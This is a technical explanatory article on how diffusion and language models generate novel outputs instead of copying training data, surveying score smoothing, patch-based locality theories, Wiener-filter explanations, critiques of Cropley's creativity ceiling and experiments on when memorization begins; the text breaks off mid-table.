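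Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, worked out what happens when a network smooths over the jump. Chen trained two-layer networks to fit the ideal score with weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's adjustable numbers small. For functions of one variable, an earlier theorem shows that this is essentially the same as penalizing the total amount of bending in the function, and a sudden jump takes a lot of bending. The trained networks kept the ideal score near the two training points and joined the two halves with a nearly straight line. Chen approximates the result like this:

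- within a distance δ of a training point, and anywhere beyond it, the score is the ideal one;
- in the middle zone, where |x| is less than 1 − δ, the score is [δ/(1 − δ)] × x/σ².

The distance δ shrinks in proportion to the noise level σ, as δ = κσ, where a smaller κ means stronger smoothing. Chen proves that, at low noise, this function bends less than twice as much as the least-bending function that fits the ideal score about as well.

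If κ = 2 and σ = 0.2, then δ = 0.4. At x = 0.3, the ideal score is 17.5, but the smoothed score is only 5. The point still moves right, but too slowly to reach +1 before the noise reaches zero. In Chen's solution, it ends at x/(1 − δ) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The training set contains nothing at 0.5, so this is a new sample.

Under the same formulas, most samples are still copies. If smoothing with κ = 2 takes over at σ = 0.2, only about 2 percent of the noisy points are in the middle zone, and the rest still end exactly on −1 or +1. With κ = 1, 16 percent of samples are new, but the training error at low noise rises from about 0.006 to about 0.075 on Chen's measure, where a network that always outputs zero would get 1. So the two-point calculation explains how new samples are possible, but not why they are the norm in large image models.

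### Why the new samples are not just blurry

A network that weakened every pull equally would leave its samples noisy. Smoothing avoids this because its effect depends on direction. Suppose the two training points lie in a plane, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Along the line through them, the ideal score has the same jump as before. At right angles to the line, the score is −y/σ², where y is the distance from the line. This is linear in y, so a penalty on bending doesn't change it.

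With the same smoothing as before, a noisy point at (0.3, 0.1) therefore loses all its sideways distance from the line and ends at (0.5, 0). With the ideal score, it would end at (1, 0). If the sampler followed the ideal score but stopped early, the point would keep some of its sideways noise. In *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* (Chen, 2026), a plain-language account of the work, the line corresponds to the "data manifold", the thin surface within the space of all possible images that contains recognizable pictures. Smoothing keeps the pull toward this surface strong but weakens the pull toward particular examples along it. The first effect produces what is measured as fidelity, and the second produces what is measured as novelty.

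Chen tested this on several small problems. With four training points on a line in a plane, a trained network's samples spread out along the line, much as the smoothed formula predicts, while samples from the ideal score collapsed onto the four points. With points spaced evenly around a circle, samples from networks trained without weight decay also filled the gaps, so ordinary gradient-based training can apparently be enough to smooth the score. Samples also filled the gaps when networks were trained on points from curved, sphere-like surfaces in up to 20 dimensions.

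In the circle example, though, the new samples lay on nearly straight lines between neighbouring training points, forming a polygon instead of a circle. With 8 training points, the middle of each side is about 8 percent of the radius inside the true circle, and with 16 it is about 2 percent. The points on a straight line between two unrelated photographs are double exposures. This kind of smoothing should therefore work well only where the training examples are so close together that the surface between them is almost flat.

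Chen calls the setting "vastly simplified". The proofs cover evenly spaced points on a line and two-layer networks, while commercial image generators have far more complicated networks and data. *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models* suggests that a model might combine traces of two known drug molecules into a third. This is a reasonable hope, but the mathematics does not cover molecules.

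In this theory, novelty comes from filling gaps between examples. With training points at −1 and +1, smoothing can produce 0.5 but never 1.5, since every sample in Chen's solution ends between the two. In the salad example, this would be a Greek salad with an amount of feta between those of two earlier ones. This is a rather cautious form of exemplar generation. Whether the gap should be filled depends on the training distribution. A value between two observed heights is almost certainly fine, but a value of 3 between the leg counts of birds and cats is a mistake. The two examples alone aren't enough to tell which case applies, and a smooth network fills the gap in both.

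### A low training error does not guarantee copying

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues show that a network can get closer to a perfect training result without copying more. They study a mathematical stand-in for very wide networks, and its behaviour during training can be solved exactly. Their analysis assumes about as many training examples as there are numbers in each example.

In this setting, the learned score splits into a simple linear function and a set of narrow bumps, one around each noisy training example. The bumps reduce the training error to nearly zero, but a sample practically never comes near a bump during generation, so it follows the linear part alone. The training error can therefore be nearly zero without any copying.

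But the outputs are poor, because by the time the error vanishes, the linear part has lost the correlations in the data and become the score of pure noise. Even at their best, models of this type only generate samples from a single multidimensional bell curve. These might match the averages and correlations of a set of photographs but would contain no recognizable objects. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues expect that escaping this limit takes networks that learn their own features, suitable architectures or data with a simpler hidden structure. Their result is still a useful warning that only the exact minimum of the training error forces a model to copy, and that a model near this minimum can produce very different outputs.

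### The same result for language models

Language models have an equivalent of the ideal score. Engineers usually train them to maximize the likelihood of the training text, as *On the Creativity of AI Agents* notes. Suppose that a model had no restrictions at all, and could choose a separate list of probabilities for every possible context, where the context is all the text so far. For one context, training would then maximize

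n₁ log p₁ + n₂ log p₂ + …,

where n₁, n₂ and so on count how often each token follows that context in the training corpus. The probabilities must add up to one, and the best choice is to set each to its observed share:

p(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context).

In a corpus of two documents, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug", the unrestricted model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of one half each after the opening "the". If it draws "cat", every later context has occurred in only one document, so every later token has a probability of 1, and the model reproduces the rest of that document. In general, each token's probability is a ratio of counts, and when these ratios are multiplied over a whole document, the counts cancel to leave the document's share of the corpus. The model's distribution is therefore the empirical distribution, as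 with the ideal score. In a real corpus, most long contexts occur only once, so an unrestricted model would soon be copying a single source.

Now restrict the model so that it sees only the last two words. "On the" occurs in both documents, once before "mat" and once before "rug", so the model has to use the same probabilities in both places. It now produces four sentences, each with a probability of one quarter:

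- the cat sat on the mat
- the dog sat on the rug
- the cat sat on the rug
- the dog sat on the mat

The last two are new. As the training formula implies, giving them probability lowers the probability of the training documents, here from one half to one quarter each.

Actual language models have a window longer than two words, and they use one set of adjustable numbers for all contexts. A training step that changes the prediction after one passage therefore also changes it after similar passages. Pereira's model did something like this more crudely, with 16 word classes that all contexts shared. The sharing determines what a model produces in contexts that never occurred in training, for which the likelihood formula has no counts. Novelty in language models therefore comes from sharing, much as it comes from smoothing in Chen's networks. Sharing can do more than fill a gap between two neighbours,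 since a pattern learned from a million documents can be applied to a subject that none of them discusses. The derivation rules out novelty only in a model with no sharing, and it sets no lower or upper limit on how good the results of sharing are.

### Cropley's ceiling

David Cropley, who studies creativity and engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, argues that the way language models produce text sets a low upper limit on their creativity, at the boundary between amateur and professional. Cropley made this argument in the preprint *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* and then in the *Journal of Creative Behaviour*. In a 2025 press release from the university, Cropley added that an LLM will never produce something truly original and effective, though a skilled writer occasionally can.

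Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, gives an account of the reasoning. Creativity needs both effectiveness E and novelty N, so Cropley multiplies them, with each on a scale from 0 to 1. When a model completes "The cat sat on the …", the probable word "mat" is effective but not novel. "Growling cloud" is novel but makes no sense. Cropley therefore sets N = 1 − E, which gives

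creativity = E × (1 − E).

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when E is one half. Cropley places that value on the Four C model, a standard scale of human creativity, at the border between everyday "little-c" and professional "Pro-c" work.

The algebra is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the equation N = 1 − E, which is much stronger than the claim that novelty tends to fall as effectiveness rises. If the relation were N = 1 − E² instead, novelty would still fall steadily from 1 to 0, but the maximum would be about 0.38. With N = (1 − E)², the maximum would be about 0.15. Dolan notes that the straight line is a simplification, but this is a serious problem when the conclusion is a specific number.

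The comparison with human creativity also depends on the decision to multiply the two ratings. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, do not discuss Cropley's paper, but they criticize plain multiplication because two middling ratings of 0.5 give an overall rating of 0.25. They prefer the geometric mean, the square root of the product, which gives 0.5. Using it would double Cropley's ceiling without changing which outputs rank highest. Because Cropley compares the score with human levels, the same work can look amateurish or respectable depending on the formula.

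### Single tokens and whole texts

The argument is most plausible for a single token. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes an experiment in which more randomness made models' answers more varied, then quickly turned them into gibberish. But the trade-off does not carry over to stories and proofs, which people judge as wholes.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it. By Cropley's rule, each token has a novelty of only 0.1. But the whole passage has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and may well be one nobody has written before. The rule works even less well when applied to the whole passage, because the passage's effectiveness is then 1 in 38,000 and its creativity rating is almost zero, however good it is. A short proof can be both new and completely correct even if every step looks routine once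 the previous step is on the page.

The rule can also be applied to text that a person wrote, because it uses only the probability that a model assigns to each token. A language model assigns some probability to every word of *Macbeth*, and E × (1 − E) cannot exceed 0.25 for any of them. The rule would therefore place Shakespeare no higher than the border between amateur and professional. He was clearly better than that, so these probabilities do not measure effectiveness. Cropley would presumably reply that the trade-off holds only inside a language model and that a model's probabilities have no bearing on how effective a human writer is. That is true, but readers do not use a model's probabilities to judge its stories either.

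An experiment on complete answers also fits the rule badly. In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses*, Wong, Goes and colleagues (2026) asked four language models for new uses of six household objects, such as a fork and a teapot. In one condition, they added a short factual note about the object to the prompt. The average novelty rating rose from 69.0 to 80.8 out of 100, and the average value rating from 71.9 to 82.3. If novelty were always one minus effectiveness, one rating should have fallen as the other rose.

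This is weak evidence about how creative the answers were, because the same four models also rated them. One sample answer from that condition suggests carving meat with a fork, which is an old use, since early forks had two tines for that purpose. But the ratings show that the two qualities can be measured separately in whole answers and can rise together. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* also rates them separately, using n-gram novelty relative to the training data for originality and a task-specific rating for quality. It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, so an output can score 0.8 on both and receive 0.8 overall.

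### Replies to Cropley

*Assistance not usurpation* shares Cropley's view. It argues that next-token prediction creates an "insurmountable novelty ceiling", and that post-training on human preferences pushes models further toward conventional text. The claim about post-training may well be right, and researchers can measure the effect. But in arguing for a ceiling, the paper describes models as selecting the most probable continuation, when they usually draw tokens at random, and a tendency toward common patterns does not set a fixed limit on novelty.

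Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* collected replies, mostly from consultants and executives, several of whom work with AI and have a stake in the answer. Jack Shaw, an e-commerce strategist, agreed with Cropley under some definitions of creativity, such as those requiring intent and a willingness to take risks. Alesha Brown, who runs a publishing consultancy, also thinks that models lack the personal reasons behind human work, but called this "an argument about agency and depth, not an ironclad mathematical proof". Iliya Rybchin, an AI consultant, called the ceiling a math error, arguing that people also recombine what they know and that "the entity with the most dots wins". His argument goes too far in the other direction, since more material does not ensure good combinations.

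In the most useful reply, James Lei, who runs a platform for legal class actions, described creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose". Cropley's formula depends on a link between probability and effectiveness, and selection breaks that link. If a model produces a particular excellent line once in 1,000 attempts, someone who asks for 1,000 lines has about a 63 percent chance of getting it at least once, and can keep it because it is good, however improbable it was.

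## Predicting outputs from patches of training images

Smoothing, as Chen describes it, fills the gaps between whole training examples, but a blend of two unrelated photographs just looks like a double exposure. Kamb and Ganguli instead explain novelty by how a model treats small regions of a picture. If it denoises each region separately, different regions can resemble different training images, and the whole picture will resemble none of them. From this idea they derived a formula that predicts, without using a neural network, which picture a trained network will produce from a particular random start. Experiments can refute such a specific prediction much more easily than a general claim about what models tend to do.

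### Locality and equivariance

The theory is about convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, at every position in an image. M(x) is the network's estimate of the score at a noisy image x, and M(x)_p is the value of that estimate at pixel p, which determines how the pixel changes in the next step.

Small filters lead to locality, which means that M(x)_p depends only on the pixels in a window around p. At any one step, two pixels whose windows don't overlap therefore change independently of each other. Using the same filter everywhere leads to equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output in the same way:

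M(Tx) = T M(x) for every shift T.

For each restriction, Kamb and Ganguli derived the function closest to the ideal score in average squared error. Like the ideal score, each function is a weighted average of pulls, but the source of the pulls changes.

With equivariance alone, the pulls come from every training image in every shifted position. A 32 × 32 image whose edges wrap around has 1,024 positions, so the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 become about 51 million. Each sample still settles on one of these, so the model can produce only shifted copies of training images. A check based on pixel distance might mistake these copies for original images.

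Locality alone has a much larger effect. The ideal score uses one set of weights for the whole picture, but under locality each pixel has its own weights, which depend only on its window. The top left of a sample might most closely match an image of a ship while the bottom right matches a truck, and each region moves toward its own match. But a patch from the top left of a training image can only appear in the top left of an output.

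With both restrictions, any patch can appear anywhere. Kamb and Ganguli call the result the equivariant local score machine. Let x_W be the window of the noisy image around pixel p, and let b run over all patches of that size in the training set, with b₀ as the centre pixel of b. Then

score at pixel p = [the sum over all b of w_b(b₀ − x_p)] / σ²,

w_b = exp(−|x_W − b|²/2σ²) / [the sum of the same expression over all patches].

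This is the formula for the ideal score with patches in place of whole images. (The original version also shrinks the patches toward zero as the noise grows, because the networks it describes do this to their training images.)

Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, so a window near an edge contains some of these zeros, which indicate its position. The version that Kamb and Ganguli mostly tested accounts for this by matching a window in a corner only to patches from that corner, and a window at an edge only to patches at the same distance from that edge.

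### What the formula can produce

Kamb and Ganguli prove that a finished picture is locally consistent if its pixel values, and the rate at which they change, converge as the noise vanishes. This means that each pixel has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch closest to the window around that pixel. The rest of the window only has to be closer to that patch than to any other. Every pixel value therefore comes from some training image, with no averaging, which is why the result doesn't look like several training images superimposed.

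Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and a 3 × 3 window. The ideal score would reproduce these two images and nothing else. The local formula has only two patches to choose from, also all black and all white. With black as 0 and white as 1, let S be the sum of the nine noisy values in a window. The weight of the white patch is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(S − 4.5)/σ²)).

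If a 3 × 3 window is brighter than mid-grey on average, its centre pixel moves toward white, and otherwise it moves toward black. In the finished picture, every pixel must have the majority colour of the window centred on it.

A lone black pixel on white breaks this rule because only one of the nine pixels in its 3 × 3 patch is black. A 4 × 4 black square breaks it at the corners, where only four of the nine pixels are black, but the rule allows the square if its four corner pixels are changed to white. The rule also allows vertical stripes if each is at least two pixels wide. If the edges wrap around, about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes fit the rule in an image 32 pixels wide, and the rule allows many other shapes. The number of permitted images grows exponentially with image size.

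The claim that outputs only recombine familiar parts is literally true of this formula, and in the last steps those parts are 3 × 3 pixels. Reusing parts that small limits novelty little more than reusing letters does in a novel. The large number of possible mosaics doesn't measure creativity, though, because most of them are as meaningless as random stripes. Whether a mosaic looks like anything depends on the earlier steps, when the windows are larger.

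### Tests on trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on small images. The first, an eight-layer ResNet, has windows that cover at most 17 × 17 pixels. The second, a U-Net, processes the image at several scales, so its windows can cover the whole image. They gave each network and the formula the same 100 random starts and compared the finished images pixel by pixel using r², which is 1 for a perfect match.

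For the ResNets, the median r² was 0.94 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.90 on FashionMNIST (clothing), 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA (celebrity faces). When the networks removed the noise in 150 steps instead of 20, the figures for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 rose to 0.94 and 0.95, and nobody has explained why. These are the medians with 150 steps:

| Network and data | Any patch anywhere | Patches from the same position only | Ideal score |
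|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The last column shows that even the ideal score's copies of training images reach an r² of 0.61 on MNIST, presumably because the digits are all pale strokes in the middle of a black square. An r² of 0.94 is therefore less impressive on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, where copies reach only 0.42.

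Among the purely convolutional networks, only the U-Net trained on faces has outputs that are better predicted by patches from the same position than by patches from anywhere. In CelebA, eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every picture, so position is useful. A U-Net can infer a pixel's position because its window can reach the borders of the image. Near the centre, the ResNet's window is too small to reach the borders, and its faces are less well structured.

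Borders also matter for digits. When Kamb and Ganguli trained a ResNet on MNIST with edges that wrapped around, so that nothing in a window indicated its position, the outputs looked more like textures than digits. The formula also predicted this change, although its r² fell to 0.77.

The formula takes only the window size at each step from the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli tried a range of sizes on separate random starts and kept the one that best matched the network. The formula therefore depends slightly on the network, but one number per step is too little information to encode a picture of a shoe.

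### The shrinking window and three-legged trousers

The best window size shrinks steadily during generation. It is large at the start, when the picture is almost pure noise. It is less than about five pixels across for the last 30 percent of the process, and reaches 3 × 3 for the last few steps.

Kamb and Ganguli offer a tentative explanation. As the noise falls, the clouds around the training images separate, and a network has to represent more distinct pulls. An equivariant network would also have to represent them at every shifted position. Small windows make this easier, because images that differ as a whole often contain nearly identical patches. The network may therefore use the largest window that still lets it represent the score efficiently. But Kamb and Ganguli could not predict the window sizes in advance.

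Because the window shrinks, a model determines the broad layout first and the details later. The shrinking window also explains why image generators are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers or limbs. Suppose a FashionMNIST picture is turning into a pair of trousers, with a faint vertical streak between the two legs. The streak will become either background or another leg. By then, the window around each of its pixels is too small to include the legs on both sides, so the number of legs already there doesn't affect which it becomes. The model can therefore produce three-legged trousers in which each part looks right on its own.

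The trained networks did produce trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the formula produced the same faults from the same random starts. This match is hard to attribute to luck or a loose measure of similarity, because nothing in the formula refers to limbs. In this theory, the independence of distant regions causes these faults and also allows the model to create new images by combining patches from different training images.

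### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Quanta Magazine (2025) summarized the finding as showing that creativity in diffusion models is a consequence of their architecture. This is a natural reading for convolutional networks, which have locality and equivariance built in. But many newer image generators use transformers, whose attention mechanism lets every part of an image influence every other part. Transformers also produce new images, even though they don't have locality built in.

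*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) compared four networks trained on CIFAR-10, including two based on transformers, with the ideal denoiser. All four stayed close to it at very high and very low noise and departed from it in similar ways in between. To measure locality, Niedoba and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change in each input pixel would alter a given output pixel. Half of the total influence came from a 13 × 13 patch at high noise and from a 3 × 3 patch at very low noise. The transformers showed the same local pattern.

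They also noticed why training might allow this. A network is trained only on noisy versions of training images. At very low noise, even a small patch is usually enough to identify the image it came from, so denoising the patch alone gives the same answer as using the whole picture. At very high noise, every training image has nearly equal weight whether the network uses a patch or the whole picture. A network that works patch by patch therefore loses accuracy only at intermediate noise. During generation, though, the picture is no longer a noisy version of any training image. The two methods then give different answers, and the trained networks behave like the patch-based one.

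Like Kamb and Ganguli, Niedoba and colleagues built a denoiser out of patches, but theirs takes patches only from the same position in the training images and averages them where they overlap. Starting from the same noise as the trained networks, it produced pictures with an average SSCD similarity of 0.55 to theirs, compared with 0.34 for the ideal denoiser. Its pictures had similar layouts and colours to the networks' pictures, such as a brown-haired person against a blue background, but they had obvious flaws because small errors midway through the process built up.

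Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, go further and argue that locality comes from the images themselves. Their argument starts with the Wiener filter, the best denoiser whose output is just a weighted sum of the input pixels. It breaks an image down into patterns of pixels that vary together across the dataset, known as principal components. If pattern i has variance λ_i², the filter multiplies the amount of that pattern in the noisy image by

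λ_i² / (λ_i² + σ²)

and adds the patterns back together. A pattern much stronger than the noise passes through almost unchanged, and a much weaker one nearly disappears.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show how this produces a window. Suppose that each has a variance of 1 and that their correlation is 0.9. The patterns are then "both brighter or both darker", with a variance of 1.9, and "one brighter, the other darker", with a variance of 0.1. Working out the filter gives these weights for estimating one of the pixels:

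| Noise σ | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

The neighbour is nearly as informative as the pixel itself at high noise, but adds almost nothing at low noise, when the pixel's own value is accurate enough. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour would have no weight at any noise level. In ordinary photographs, correlation is strongest between nearby pixels, so the filter has a window that shrinks as the noise falls, even though no window was built in. This predicts the window size, which Kamb and Ganguli did not.

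Lukoianov and colleagues found that a U-Net and a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 had similar patterns of sensitivity, and that both resembled the Wiener filter. The pattern was quite different on CelebA-HQ, a set of centred faces. There it depended on the pixel's position and included distant areas, so that pixels in one eye were linked to pixels in the other.

Their best evidence comes from changing the data. They added a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 training image, always in the same place but in a random colour for each image. This made the pixels in the W vary together, however far apart they were, without changing the average image. They then trained a U-Net from scratch. At low noise, where its window would normally be small, its sensitivity took the shape of the W. The network had the same architecture as before, so the change must have come from the data.

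They also replaced the square window in the patch formula with the pixels that the Wiener filter uses, and dropped equivariance, which didn't help. Their comparison with a trained U-Net gave these average values of r²:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
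| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net, trained separately | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The scores for Kamb and Ganguli's formula are far below the ones they reported, probably in part because the measures differ. This version of r² counts errors in overall brightness and contrast and can fall below zero, while Kamb and Ganguli describe theirs as a correlation, which ignores such errors. The networks and the number of steps also differed, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

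The Wiener filter scores 0.82 on faces, even though on its own it is limited to a single bell curve and can get little more than the average layout and colouring of a face right. A high r² on centred faces is therefore weak evidence that a formula has captured how a network draws one. On MNIST, even the best formula scores only about half as high as a second U-Net trained on the same data from different random settings. Two such networks turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, so the outcome depends little on chance.

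The W experiment makes it hard to argue that locality comes only from the architecture. But the data can't be the whole explanation either, because the ideal denoiser fits the same data and its output depends on every pixel. The Wiener filter is local because it is the best *linear* denoiser, so Lukoianov and colleagues' explanation works only if trained networks favour a nearly linear function over a perfect fit. The architecture also limits which pixels a network can use, since no dataset could make the ResNet use pixels outside its 17 × 17 window. Kamb and Ganguli's tests are consistent with both factors mattering. Their U-Net could have used position on any dataset, but it did so fully only on faces, where position was informative. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, also argue that neither architecture nor data is enough by itself.

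*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) brings formulas of this kind into one framework. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) helps explain why small windows work so well. A training set of reasonable size can cover small patches thoroughly but can't come close to covering whole images. With black and white pixels, there are 512 ways to fill a 3 × 3 window and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to fill a 32 × 32 image. According to this theory, the windows needed to denoise images well are about as large as those that realistic datasets can cover. The paper also notes that real images have longer-range structure than correlations between pairs of pixels capture, which limits any method based on the Wiener filter.

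### Attention, prompts and large image generators

Attention violates the theory's main assumption because it directly connects distant parts of an image. Kamb and Ganguli still tested their formula on a publicly available U-Net with attention layers, pretrained on CIFAR-10. They reused the window sizes they had fitted to their ResNet. The median r² between the formula's predictions and the U-Net's outputs was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score.

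The pictures fell into three rough groups. Some were incoherent and closely matched the formula's mosaic. Others were coherent but looked little like it. In the largest group, the network's picture was coherent and still resembled the mosaic, as if the network had picked out a recognizable object, sharpened its outline and smoothed the background. In these cases, the patches apparently supply much of the picture's content, while attention helps turn it into an object. A formula with an r² of 0.77 could still miss important features of the pictures, since the difference between a dog and a dog-coloured patchwork may involve relatively few pixels.

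Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, extended the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. Their analysis suggests that this layer makes local features consistent across the whole image, a consistency that the three-legged trousers lack. They confirmed this on a small dataset designed for the purpose. This is a step toward a theory of attention, but large generators have many attention layers throughout the network and train on far more varied images.

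Other work extends the approach to models that receive instructions about what to draw. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* tests whether such models can generate scenes with more simple objects than any training image contains, and finds that they can in some cases but not in others. Its theory links success to a second kind of locality, in which each part of the picture depends on only a few pixels and a few parts of the instructions. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends locality and equivariance to diffusion models that use discrete symbols instead of continuous pixel values, but leaves models with attention for future work. In a 2026 conference talk, *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Kamb reported that the original theory also predicts the outputs of more powerful diffusion models early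 in their training.

Kamb and Ganguli, Niedoba and colleagues, and Lukoianov and colleagues all compared their formulas with networks that produce images of at most 64 × 64 pixels without text prompts. Today's large text-to-image systems follow detailed prompts, use attention heavily and often work on a compressed version of the image, in which each position represents a whole block of pixels. A mosaic in that compressed space would have larger and more abstract pieces than a mosaic of pixels. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* gives some support to this idea, since its theory also covers combinations of features such as style and content. If the pieces can be whole styles and kinds of object, recombining them could produce far more interesting pictures than recombining 3 × 3 patches. However, a high r² on small photographs is not evidence that large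 systems work this way.

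## Controlled training: data, time and architecture

A diffusion model with unlimited capacity and training would only copy, so something must stop real networks from doing the same. It could be the amount of data, the length of training, the architecture or the images themselves. Researchers can separate these factors by training many small models that differ in one respect and counting the copies among their outputs. They need small training sets, because with a large one copying may never start within a practical training run.

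### When copying begins

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. At 40 points during each run, they generated 10,000 faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

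In networks with 4 million adjustable numbers, FID stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared later, and the delay grew with the number of training images n:

copying starts after about 300 × n steps.

For 1,024 faces, that is about 307,000 steps. A network trained on that many faces produced no copies after 190,000 steps, when its FID was 35.1, but 47.2 percent of its outputs were copies after 1.62 million steps. For 32,768 faces, the same rule gives nearly 10 million steps, and after 11 million the network's error on test images was still close to its error on training images. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying would start before the images stopped improving.

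Doubling a network's width roughly halved both the training time before it produced good images and the training time before it started copying training images. As a result, the smallest training set that left a gap between the two times was about the same for networks with 1 million and 16 million parameters.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying started later with more training faces, even when each face was used equally often. They trained some networks on all their faces at every step, using sets of 128 to 512, so the number of times each face had been used depended only on the number of steps. The delay therefore can't be explained only by each image being used less often in a larger set.

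Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to abrupt changes in the ideal score between training examples at low noise. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first and abrupt changes much later. In a simplified network that the researchers could solve exactly, the error in each component of the learned function shrinks like e^(−λτ), where τ is training time and λ is how fast the network learns that component. λ doesn't depend on n for components that reflect the training distribution as a whole, but is roughly proportional to 1/n for those that reflect individual examples.

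If the two speeds are 1 and 1/n, then at τ = 5 the network has learned 99.3 percent of the general component. It has learned only 0.5 percent of the specific component with 1,000 examples, and about 0.25 percent with 2,000. If training stops here, the learned score is smooth, much like the one Chen described, and the network produces new samples for the same reason.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportional delay in much larger networks. Their models had about 500 million adjustable numbers, roughly ten times the number of colour values in their largest training set of 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1 percent for that set to 100 percent for the smaller ones. But when they stopped training on the largest set just before copying began, the model had an FID of 5.4 and produced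 no copies, so a network with enough room to store its training set doesn't have to copy it. The delay was also proportional when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and when they trained a diffusion model for text on short extracts from Wikipedia.

Engineers often stop training when the error on test data reaches its minimum, but by then the outputs may already be closer than normal to the training data. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on two datasets with no images in common and compared the outputs. They found that the outputs became unusually close to the training images while the test error was still falling. Their explanation is that networks first learn coarse structure, which hardly depends on the particular examples, and later learn finer features, for which individual examples matter more.

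### The settings that affect quality

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on parts of CIFAR-10, varying the number of training images (2,048 to 16,384), the network size (3 million to 201 million parameters), the batch size (16 to 128 images per step), and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update (0.00001 to 0.0004). Because FID and similar measures don't distinguish copies from new images, Marion and Wu compared the best fidelity each network reached before it began copying.

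| Change | Start of copying | Best fidelity before copying |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Sooner | Better |
| Larger batches | After proportionally fewer steps | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Later than the larger adjustments alone would predict | Better |

In classical statistics, a model's size matters relative to the amount of data, so enlarging the model should have the opposite effect to adding data. The two changes do have opposite effects on when copying starts, but both improve fidelity.

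The result for batches is hard to reconcile with Bonnaire and colleagues' test. If doubling the batch always halved the number of steps before copying, a batch containing the whole training set would make copying start at the same step regardless of the training set's size, but in their test it didn't. The two groups used different training algorithms on real images, and Marion and Wu's largest batch was only as large as the other group's smallest, so the relationship may change at larger batch sizes, though nobody appears to have checked.

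Marion and Wu found that the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training, a pattern known as double descent. They had predicted that it would fall until copying began and then rise. The pattern appeared whether they compared the generated images with training images or test images. For part of the run, the network had a low training error but produced a set of images that differed substantially from real ones. This might be because the network learned broad structure and fine detail at different speeds, but Marion and Wu found no meaningful pattern when they separated the error by noise level. They noticed a similar bump in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curves for faces, but did not see one in their own comparable experiments on ImageNet.

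Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that big diffusion models rarely copy their training data because training ends long before copying would begin. They see what a network learns before that point as the more pressing question. Stopping early doesn't explain why the outputs are good pictures, only why they aren't copies.

### Learning a rule before copying

Photographs are a poor test of what a network has learned, because nobody can write down the rules that make a picture a plausible face. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) used artificial images that follow an exact rule. Each image has 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of G pixels, and every group must contain an even number of black ones. With G = 3, a group can be all white or have two black pixels, which allows four patterns. Twelve such groups make 4¹², or about 16.8 million,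 images that follow the rule. They trained a diffusion transformer on 4,096 of these.

Larger groups make the rule much harder to learn, because the colour of any one pixel depends on all the others in its group. These are the approximate times for training sets of 4,096 images:

| Pixels per group | Legal patterns per group | Steps before 90 percent of outputs follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
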